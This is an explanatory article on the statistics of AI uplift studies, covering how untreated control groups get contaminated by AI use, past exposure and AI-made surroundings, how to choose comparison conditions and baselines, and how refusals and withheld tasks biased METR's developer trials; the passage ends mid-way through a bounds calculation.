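# Finding untreated control groups when everyone already uses AI assistants

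## Why studies of AI need an untreated group, and how AI gets into it

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, randomly give some of them the AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The participants without the AI are the control group, and their results are used to estimate what the others would have achieved without it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace the method to medical trials, where researchers spent decades learning to keep bias out of such comparisons. They also call the name "uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies, such as a trial of software developers by the research organisation METR, find no gain.

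Suppose a consultancy wants to know whether a writing assistant helps its analysts. Half of them write a report with the assistant and half without it, and a grader who does not know which is which scores every report out of 100. The analysts with the assistant average 71, the others 65, and the difference of 6 points is the uplift. (All the scores in this example, here and in the tables below, are invented.)

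### Potential outcomes and randomisation

The assistant's effect on an analyst is the difference between the score that analyst would get on a task with it, Y(1), and the score the same analyst would get on the same task without it, Y(0). Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. They might look like this for four analysts.

| Analyst | Without the assistant, Y(0) | With the assistant, Y(1) | Effect |
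|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Ben | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Carla | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Dan | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 71 | 6 |

Each analyst writes the report only once, so one of the two scores in every row of the table is missing. The missing score is the counterfactual, the outcome that the same person would have had under the other condition. Researchers can only estimate it, and the obvious way is to use the score of someone else who worked under that condition.

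Borrowing goes wrong if people choose for themselves. Say Carla and Dan, the strongest writers, are also the keenest on new software and take the assistant. They average 77, Ana and Ben average 55, and the difference is 22 points, nearly four times the true average effect. The observed difference breaks down exactly:

observed difference = average effect among those who took the assistant + (their average Y(0) − the others' average Y(0))

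That is 2 + (75 − 55) = 22. The term in brackets is selection bias, because Carla and Dan would have written better reports even without AI.

Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average. There are six ways to give the assistant to two of these four people, and the resulting differences are −10, −2, 6, 6, 14 and 22, which average 6. A single assignment can still be far off, but that error shrinks as the groups grow. The sixteen uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. Random assignment is especially useful because it also works on traits that nobody has thought to measure.

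### Two assumptions that a coin toss does not supply

The notation relies on two unstated assumptions. Writing Y(1) and Y(0) as single numbers assumes that "with the assistant" and "without the assistant" each refer to one well-defined condition. Paskov and colleagues point out that a developer can change an AI system mid-study without telling anyone. If some participants use the old version and others use the new one, there is no single Y(1) to estimate. If the change reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the study measures the effect of a system that changed while people were using it.

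The same requirement applies to Y(0). An analyst on a laptop with no network connection is working without AI, and an analyst whose search engine shows an AI summary above the links is also working without AI in a looser sense. If both are in one control group, the group's average score doesn't measure performance under either condition.

The other assumption is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. If Carla has the assistant and shows Ben an outline it wrote, Ben's score is not his Y(0), even though he never used the assistant. Statisticians call this interference. It is likely in classrooms, laboratories and offices, where people often exchange ideas.

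### Three routes into the control group

AI gets into a control group most directly when a control participant uses an assistant. They may do so openly, because it is built into a program that nobody thinks of as AI, or secretly, because the task is dull and a phone is within reach. This is contamination if the study's rules told the participant not to use one. If one in three of the consultancy's control analysts did it, and gained as much as everyone else, the control average would rise from 65 to 67 and the measured uplift would drop from 6 to 4.

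It is unclear how much prohibiting AI helps. In autumn 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed nearly 3,800 US college students, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) reports that 53% said their institution discourages or bans AI, and only 13% said they never use it for schoolwork. Even if all the students who never use AI attended those institutions, at least 40% of all students would be using it despite their institution's discouragement or ban. However, a college's disapproval is a weaker deterrent than an experimenter in the room.

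AI also enters an untreated group through people's past use of it. An analyst who relied on an assistant last month may have lost or gained skills since then, and taking the assistant away does not undo that. Habits change too. In Gallup polling reported by Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users of AI at work say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort. People who write less may become slower at it, but a survey of how they spend their time cannot show whether they do. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) suggest in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* that essay writing may be underdeveloped in students who already rely on AI, but they offer this as a reason to continue teaching essay writing, not as a measurement.

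Practice also matters in the group using AI, because what people get out of an assistant depends on how they prompt it and how well they judge its answers. Participants' expectations can affect the results too, since no placebo can pass for a chatbot and everyone knows which group they are in. An analyst who is used to having help may see an afternoon without it as a handicap and try either less hard or harder.

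The last way AI reaches control participants is through their surroundings. They read web pages and handouts, use search engines and work from colleagues' drafts, and AI may have helped produce any of these. This is spillover, and it can happen even when participants obey every rule. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, in which a fifth said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Across the tasks where people used AI, they kept 66% of its output unchanged or with minor edits, so a colleague's memo may be lightly edited AI text. Programmers' reference sources are changing too. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said that they visit the question-and-answer site less for simple questions.

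### Balanced is not the same as absent

Randomisation does not prevent differences in AI use during a study, because that use happens after people are assigned to groups. It does balance past AI use between the groups, apart from chance differences, and both groups encounter AI through the same search results and colleagues. Past use and surroundings therefore can't create selection bias, though they can still change the measured effect.

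| Setting (invented averages) | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used AI before | 65 | 71 | 6 |
| Everybody has used it for two years | 60 | 74 | 14 |
| The same, with AI-written guides and drafts all around | 64 | 75 | 11 |

Two years of relying on the assistant have lowered these analysts' unaided skill by 5 points, while practice has raised their performance with it by 3. The guides and drafts then add 4 points for people without an assistant but only 1 for people with one, who could have produced much the same material themselves.

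Every difference in the table is correct for its own setting. A flawless trial among the experienced analysts in the middle row gives 14, and so does a flawless trial with a million of them. But suppose the consultancy asks what AI has done for its reports altogether, compared with a world in which nobody had it. Let Y(a, h, s) be the score given the assistant during the task (a), a history of using AI (h) and surroundings that contain AI (s), each 1 for present and 0 for absent. Today's trial estimates

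Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,1,1) = 75 − 64 = 11,

whereas the consultancy's question is about

Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0) = 75 − 65 = 10.

The trial doesn't include the 65, which comes from analysts who had never used AI and worked among others who hadn't either. No method of assigning today's analysts to groups can recreate such a group. The two numbers are close in this example only because the lost skill and the helpful surroundings nearly cancel. With the lost skill alone, the trial would give 14, while the answer to the consultancy's question is 74 − 65 = 9. In general, the error can go in either direction.

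### How many people are still untreated

How much this matters in practice depends on whom a researcher wants to study. Judging this also requires separating the share of people who have ever used AI from the share who use it every day, two figures that headlines tend to merge.

More than half of US employees use AI at work rarely or never, and far fewer use it daily than occasionally. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup's figure for at least occasional use was 21% in 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national tracker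 in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours.

Stephenson and Armstrong report that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used AI in some way that academic year, up from 66% two surveys earlier. This included translation tools and automatic captions, but 94% had also used generative AI at some time to help with assessed work. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites a US survey by Inside Higher Ed in which 85% of 1,038 students had used generative AI for coursework in the past year, and a US Gallup poll in which 57% used AI at least weekly and one in five used it daily.

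AI use varies widely between campuses. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found that 84% of students at one unnamed university used generative AI every week. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28% had not used it at all during the school year and only 13% used it often or very often. Students of the humanities and of interdisciplinary subjects there were the least likely to use AI, so the non-users were not a random sample of the college. A researcher who simply recruits the remaining non-users as a control group brings back the existing differences between groups that randomisation is meant to remove.

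Estimates of AI use among software developers are high and hard to reconcile. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Among developers who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to the 2026 survey. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also reports that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but that figure probably describes people who already use it daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller April poll in which 21% used neither agents nor any other AI-assisted technology, up from 14% the year before. By contrast, DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief, says the toolmaker JetBrains found in November that 96% of employed developers use at least one AI tool at work.

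Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from who answers and what they are asked. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers, who mostly hear of the survey through the company's website, blog and email list, and that the company reworded its main question about AI in 2026. A rise or fall of a few points between surveys is therefore weak evidence that AI use has changed, though there is little doubt that most developers now use AI.

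### Who relies on the result

An employer deciding whether to pay for an assistant can accept most of this, because the effect of giving or withholding the tool among its current staff, with their existing habits, is close to what it needs to know. A school has a harder question. It wants to find out what pupils learn and fail to learn with AI, and a control group whose members wrote last year's essays with a chatbot already shows part of that effect.

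The stakes are highest in uplift studies of dangerous tasks, which developers and governments use to judge whether an AI system would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Paskov and colleagues describe what now creates demand for this evidence. The European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and developers have set themselves risk thresholds that depend on evaluations. The system under test looks less dangerous than it is if control participants secretly use a chatbot, and more dangerous than it is if they have forgotten how to search the scientific literature for themselves. A regulator who sees only the final difference between the groups cannot tell which has happened.

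## Deciding what "without AI" should mean

Suppose the consultancy's writing assistant gets a new model, and the firm wants to know how much time the new model saves. (The times here are invented.) An analyst who has used AI daily for two years writes a client summary in 40 minutes with the new model. She needs 50 minutes with last year's model and 75 with no AI at all. If she had never used AI, she would need 60. The new model therefore saves her 20% of the time compared with using last year's model, 47% compared with working without AI now, and 33% compared with never having used AI.

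All three percentages are correct, so researchers have to decide beforehand on a target comparison, the exact pair of conditions whose difference they want to estimate. (Statisticians say "estimand".)

### Four comparisons

Y(a, h, e) is the outcome in minutes, using the notation of the earlier trial but with e instead of s for the surroundings. The tool a can now be 0 for no AI, 1 for last year's model or 2 for the new one, while the history h and the surroundings e are still either 0 or 1. Today's analyst takes 40 minutes with the new model, so Y(2,1,1) = 40, and researchers can compare her with four others.

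| Compared with | Condition | Minutes | Time saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's user deprived of AI | Y(0,1,1) | 75 | 47% | Staffing |
| A never-exposed person | Y(0,0,1) | 60 | 33% | Schooling |
| Today's user keeping existing AI | Y(1,1,1) | 50 | 20% | Releasing a model |
| A person in a society that never had AI | Y(0,0,0) | Unknown | Unknown | Judging AI's total effect |

A manager working out how many analysts the firm would need if it gave up its AI subscription should use the 75 minutes. An experiment can measure this difference directly by randomly assigning half of today's analysts to work without AI, provided that they agree to do so and comply. But 47% overstates what AI has added since before the firm adopted it, because 15 of the 35 minutes saved exist only because the analyst has become slower at working without AI.

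A head teacher deciding whether eleven-year-olds should start using AI wants to know how pupils who grow up with it will differ from pupils who never use it. That difference is much harder to estimate. If researchers find some never-exposed pupils and lend half of them the new model for an afternoon, they estimate the effect on beginners, which is the difference between Y(2,0,1) and Y(0,0,1). One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects a complete novice to gain little, but thinks the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. To include the effect of such learning, researchers must also randomise pupils' history with AI, by assigning never-exposed pupils to years with it or years without it. This may still be possible with young children, but it is close to impossible with British undergraduates, nearly all of whom have already used AI.

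Schools also have to consider exams, which pupils take without AI, so the relevant comparison there is between Y(0,1,1) and Y(0,0,1). If the analyst's figures held for pupils, those with a history of AI use would need 75 minutes and the others 60. Years of AI use would then make pupils faster with AI but slower without it.

A developer deciding whether to release the new model can usually treat existing models as the baseline, because people will go on using them either way. The effect of the release is then only the drop from 50 minutes to 40. This comparison is the easiest to set up, since nobody has to give up a tool they already use. Medical researchers call this kind of control condition an active comparator. However, a trial at the time of release measures only what people can do with the skills they have then. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often conflate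 how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice following a launch. People who work on safety often want the second figure, but no participant has had those years of practice yet.

A finance ministry that wants to know AI's total effect on the country's output needs Y(0,0,0). No trial can measure it, because even one that randomises whole schools or towns changes only the local part of the surroundings. Y(0,0,0) could be above or below 60 minutes. If AI-written guides now save an unaided newcomer 10 minutes, it is 70 minutes and the total saving is 43%. If the forums where people used to answer each other's questions have emptied, and this adds 5 minutes to the newcomer's time, it is 55 minutes and the saving is 27%.

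### Controls and baselines in practice

Researchers who run uplift studies mean different things by "without AI". Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of them and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Some restricted their control groups to basic internet search or software without AI, while others provided human experts or a different program. One interviewee pointed out that control participants always have some technology. For example, programmers already had editors that completed code before the coding assistant Copilot. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers choose controls for their own studies.

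The meaning of a control condition can change over time, even if it is carefully worded. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants that compared access to a model with "the baseline of existing resources (i.e., the internet)". Chatbots are now existing resources too, so the same words could mean either no AI or last year's model. Anthropic has instead put a date on the control condition, specifying "2023 level online resources", according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. That restricts the tool and part of the surroundings, but it doesn't remove the participants' past experience with AI.

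*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations define "uplift" in incompatible ways. The research institute RAND uses it to mean any improvement in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The paper also notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the humans in the comparison have AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports the same difficulty, and says the concept became clearer once the researchers described a specific actor with specific motives and resources.

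Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control from a baseline, a distinction these definitions tend to blur. A control is the comparison group within one study, which researchers need to identify the effect. A baseline is a reference point for comparing the size of effects across studies or over time. The consultancy might use analysts with last year's model as its control and the 60 minutes the job took in 2021 as its baseline.

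The distinction matters because a series of sound trials can still mislead. Suppose each year's model cuts the time a task takes by 20% compared with the year before, and a regulator steps in only if a model saves more than 25%. A 60-minute task then takes 48 minutes after one year, 38 after two and 31 after three. The regulator never steps in, although the time has fallen by 49%. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

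The interviewees propose conventions under which researchers would name the technology or way of working that the AI displaces, adopt standard bundles of controls and baselines for common settings such as academic research, and base both choices on the decision that the result will inform. Paskov and colleagues present these as possibilities and do not advocate any particular one. Kelly and colleagues are more prescriptive. They want every study to name its comparison condition in the title and to justify choosing no tool, a placebo interface, another tool or standard practice. But these four options only describe what participants use during the study. Past AI use falls under separate guidelines on who may take part, so a study could fully follow the rule about control conditions and still leave h unclear.

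### Time saved and value gained

Each figure so far is for a single fixed task. Outside a trial, people who get AI also change which tasks they do, so the time they save can differ from the value they gain. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures. Each is a ratio between the results with and without AI, arranged so that a bigger number means a bigger gain. A task that falls from 60 minutes to 40 therefore has an uplift of 1.5, or +50%, although AI saves only 33% of the time.

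METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) take an hour each, and the engineer completes four of both. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer now completes four documents and eight pull requests. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general formulas, where t₀ and t₁ are the hours that a task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of each task that the person chooses to do without and with it:

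uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀ = 8 / 6, or +33%

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁ = 12 / 8, or +50%

The gain in value lies between the two. With AI, the engineer could have done 8/6 as much of the old mix, so the new mix they chose instead must be worth at least that much. Without AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done only two thirds of it in an eight-hour day. They chose the old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the full new mix, and value therefore rose by no more than half. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a gain of 41%.

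This argument holds only if doubling every task doubles the value, and if people spend their time where it is worth most, with accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. METR concedes that the order could reverse if people misjudge the speedups, or if they use AI now to learn how to use it later.

The gap can be very large for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, but the author had built almost none before, which suggests the apps were never worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest. Respondents to a METR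 survey (2026) also reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

Measuring output instead of time has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That baseline is a mixture, because it starts before ChatGPT's release and ends two years after it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that research output did not rise eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming that the code is as good and concise as before, Kwa still concludes that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, though colleagues at METR disagree.

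Estimates for the whole economy can unintentionally mix old and new tasks. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly use the Claude chatbot for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for the requests they bring to it by 80%. From this they derived a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR suspects that this estimate is too high, because the 11% describes broad categories of work as they were before AI, whereas the 80% comes from the particular requests that people chose to give to Claude. A translator may save 80% of the time on those requests and much less on the rest of the category.

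For a trial, it therefore matters who picks the tasks and when. A task list from 2021 will tend to understate the gain in value, and a list of what people do today will tend to overstate it. METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 trials of developers fell in between, which makes the results harder to interpret. Fixing the task carries a further risk in misuse studies, because an attacker with AI might take a different route. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others.

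### Is the never-exposed comparison obsolete?

There is a good case for no longer using people who have never been exposed to AI as the baseline. A firm can hire few programmers who have never used AI, and students cannot undo their past use, so people making decisions about either group can rarely choose between a current user and someone never exposed. Paskov and colleagues warn that outdated baselines can produce comparisons that no longer reflect realistic conditions. The case is stronger in misuse research. Someone planning an attack can already consult last year's model, so researchers who give their control group only a search engine will count that model's help as part of the new model's effect.

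This argument is convincing for a firm buying software, and mostly convincing for a single release. It doesn't apply to AI's total effect, which is by definition a comparison with a world without AI. It also doesn't help with young children, because adults can still choose a life without AI for them.

Comparing each model only with the last one can also let misuse risk build up unnoticed, which is the boiling-frog problem again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guards against this by using baselines with fixed dates. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Testing for this therefore requires a comparison group without modern assistants. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's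 own researchers in 2024, who already had chatbots, so the comparison group needs early versions of these assistants.

A baseline that limits people to 2021 tools still depends on who is using them. On the consultancy's figures, a habitual AI user takes 75 minutes to do the task with those tools, while someone who has never been exposed to AI takes 60. The new model saves 47% of the time compared with the first person and 33% compared with the second, so it would exceed an invented threshold of 40% only in the first comparison. OpenAI's wording specifies the tools and the novice's technical background, but not whether the novice has spent the past two years asking a chatbot.

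## Recruiting people and tasks for work without AI

A study that compares people with and without AI needs participants who will agree to work without it and bring tasks they are willing to do that way. METR has tried this twice with software developers. The first trial mostly succeeded. In the second, which began only months later, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR came to distrust its own result.

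### The two METR trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier trial, which covered February to June 2025. Of the 51 developers who expressed interest, the researchers chose about 20 who knew their open-source projects well, and ended up with data from 16. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

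Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked or no generative AI at all. Search engines were still allowed for tasks without AI. Because the researchers randomized tasks rather than developers, nearly every developer worked under both conditions.

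Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% longer. Including F corrects for harder tasks landing in one group by chance. Without any correction, the AI tasks took 34% longer, partly because they were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

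METR started another study in August 2025 with almost the same design, but with newer AI tools and much lower pay. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results separately for returning and new developers.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning | Late 2025, new |
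|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The interval for the returning developers also overlaps with the one from early 2025, so the estimates alone don't establish that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up. The new developers are even harder to compare with the original 16, because many worked on smaller and less mature projects. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

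### Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work

According to METR (2026), the main problem was that more developers now refused to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

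The study randomizes only the tasks of developers who agree to take part, so its results can be accurate for them but misleading for developers in general. METR believes it is missing the developers with the highest hopes for AI. If they also save the most time with it, the study underestimates the average time saved. But people like AI for reasons other than speed. After the earlier trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had given them, even though AI had slowed the group down (most of them thought it had sped them up). Developers who refuse to give up AI because it makes work more pleasant may save no more time with it than others do, so losing them would not necessarily bias the estimate.

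Developers also withhold tasks before the coin toss, and the effect is easy to calculate. In this invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI.

| | Time saved by AI | All tasks | Tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 10% | 70 | 70 |
| Tasks that suit AI | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Average saving | | 25% | 16% |

The developer keeps back 20 of the 30 tasks that suit AI, on which the average saving is 60%. That leaves 10 of those tasks and 70 others with an average saving of 10%. The average saving on these 80 tasks is (70 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 80, or about 16%, compared with 25% for all 100. Using ten times as many tasks, submitted in the same way, would make the estimate more precise but leave it at about 16%.

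The example assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. In the earlier trial, they forecast an average time saving of 24%, which was badly wrong, but they ranked their tasks quite well. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where developers expected AI to cut the time by at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The tasks that developers withheld later in the year therefore probably had larger savings, which supports METR's view that its later estimate is a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

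Unfinished tasks are more damaging, because developers abandon them after random assignment, so the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable. Suppose each group has ten tasks, eight that take one hour and two that take six, and AI doesn't change how long any of them take. Both groups should average two hours per task. If developers abandon the two long tasks when they have to work without AI, the average without AI drops to one hour, and AI appears to double the time. Adjusting for forecast difficulty helps only if the developers foresaw which tasks would be hard. The bias would be reversed if developers mostly abandoned quick, trivial tasks, but they seem more likely to abandon hard ones.

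In the earlier trial, abandoned tasks hardly affected the result. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Those who finished everything were 21% slower with AI, and those who finished all their no-AI tasks were 42% slower, the opposite of what one would expect if abandoned tasks had caused the slowdown. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard, but they told the researchers that the ban on AI was not the reason.

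Working on tasks in parallel makes time hard to measure, and the error can go either way depending on how developers log their hours. A developer who runs two agents for an hour and finishes two tasks might log an hour for each or half an hour for each. Logging the full hour twice makes AI look slower than it is, while leaving out the time spent checking on an agent makes it look faster. METR judged this problem and the unfinished tasks less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks. It also noted that code quality and the amount of testing and documentation sometimes differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time did not always involve the same work.

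### A reanalysis of the later trial

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to gauge how much selection might matter. TFD found that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a gain of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer with the largest estimated gain, it saved 25%.

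TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the top of the sample. The two kinds of task differ by 7 points, so the estimate for the missing tasks is 6 + 7 = 13%. Averaging this with the observed 6% gives 9.5%. For the missing developers, the calculation starts from the best developer's 25%. Adding 7 points for the missing tasks gives 32%, and the average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. These are rounded percentages, and TFD's own calculation gives 20%.

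TFD chose values that lean towards large savings and warns that no such exercise can truly correct for missing data. The assumption that half are missing looks especially high. METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers had withheld *some* tasks, which could mean one task in twenty, and METR describes selection as affecting a minority of both developers and tasks. But the missing developers may not resemble anyone in the sample, and a developer who refuses to work without AI at all might gain far more than 25%. The reanalysis is best read as showing that a true saving of 20% is compatible with a measured 6%, but it is much weaker as evidence that the saving was 20%.

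### Ways to keep people and tasks in the study

Researchers could try to reduce refusals by paying more. METR thinks its pay cut contributed to the refusals, but that developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause. Its data can't separate the two effects, because pay fell while the tools improved. A researcher could measure the effect of pay by offering randomly chosen fees at recruitment and comparing acceptance rates.

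Raising pay quickly becomes expensive. The 246 tasks in the earlier trial took about two hours each, so the working time alone cost roughly $74,000. Eight hundred tasks of that length would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Higher pay may also attract people who want the money but resent the restriction, and some of them will use AI secretly. An estimated 13% of the control group did so in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). An hourly fee also gives developers little reason to submit a task they dread. METR considered bonuses for completed tasks in its earlier trial but decided against them because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards.

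Going without AI for a weekend is easier to accept than going without it for half of two months' work. METR co-organised a hackathon in San Francisco at which more than 100 programmers competed. The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports that the organisers randomly assigned 37 teams to work with or without AI. They had announced this on the event's page, *Man vs. Machine*, so everyone who signed up knew they might have to work without AI.

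Three teams from each side reached the final, and a team with AI won. This is weak evidence about whether AI helped, because an even split among six finalists would happen about 31% of the time if AI made no difference, and about 22% of the time if AI teams were twice as likely as the others to take each place. Scoring every team's entry would give much better evidence, but a weekend project would still start from nothing, whereas much professional programming consists of changing large existing programs. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI was less helpful on that kind of work.

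Researchers can also set the task themselves, so that participants cannot withhold tasks. This was the usual design before METR let developers choose their own, and Becker and colleagues give a reason for the change. They cite an experiment in which developers wrote a basic web server and were 56% faster with AI, and object that such a task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the material AI models are trained on. Setting the task also doesn't stop people from refusing to take part or giving up halfway.

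METR has since returned to fixed tasks, but without a group that works unaided. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason developers had for refusing. But because both groups used AI, the pilot cannot measure how either would have done without it.

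Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people, since agreeing to a chance of no AI at all is a bigger commitment than agreeing to do half one's tasks without it. If developers list their tasks after learning their group, those without AI may leave out painful tasks that those with AI include, so the groups would no longer be doing comparable work.

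This design also needs more participants. Fourteen tasks by one developer tell a researcher less than 14 tasks by 14 developers, because one person's times tend to resemble each other. The usual approximation for the effective number of observations is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of tasks, m is the number per person, and ρ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how alike one person's results are. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, N is 798. If ρ is 0.3, those tasks are worth about 163 independent ones, and if it is 0.05, about 484. METR might be nearer the second figure, because in its earlier trial the identity of the developer explained little about task times once the forecasts were taken into account.

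### Recording what is missing

None of these remedies will persuade everyone, so a study should at least record which people and tasks it has lost. Kelly and colleagues list selection and dropout among the threats to a trial of AI, and they want each study to state which people and tasks its findings cover. To do so, researchers need to record how many people they invited, how many declined and why, and how many tasks participants held back. METR already asks developers to forecast how long every task will take with and without AI. Asking for the same two forecasts on withheld tasks would take a few minutes and show how unusual those tasks are.

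A researcher who knows only how many tasks are missing can still put limits on the average saving. In the invented example above, suppose the researcher knows that 20 of the 100 tasks are missing and assumes that AI never makes a task slower. The saving on each missing task must lie between 0% and 100%. The average saving over all 100 tasks is therefore at least (80 × 16.25% + 20 × 0%) / 100, or 13%, and at most (80 × 16.25% + 20 × 100%) / 100, or 33%. The true average, 25%, lies between these limits. If AI might lengthen a missing task by as much as half, the lower limit falls to 3%.

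This reasoning is associated with the economist Charles Manski. It replaces each missing result first with the worst possible value and then with the best, without assuming anything about why results are missing. It also works for dropout after random assignment. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides realistic numbers, though it tested a procedure for working with AI and had no group without AI. It assigned 97 pairs of employees to the procedure and 97 to a control group. In the control group, 93 pairs produced a document, compared with 71 in the procedure group, probably because the procedure took too long for the time available.

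Suppose that graders scored the documents out of 100, and that the average was 70 under the procedure and 65 in the control group. (These scores are invented.) The apparent effect is 5 points. For the lower limit, the 26 missing pairs under the procedure get 0 and the four missing control pairs get 100:

(71 × 70 + 26 × 0)/97 − (93 × 65 + 4 × 100)/97 = 51.2 − 66.4 = −15.2

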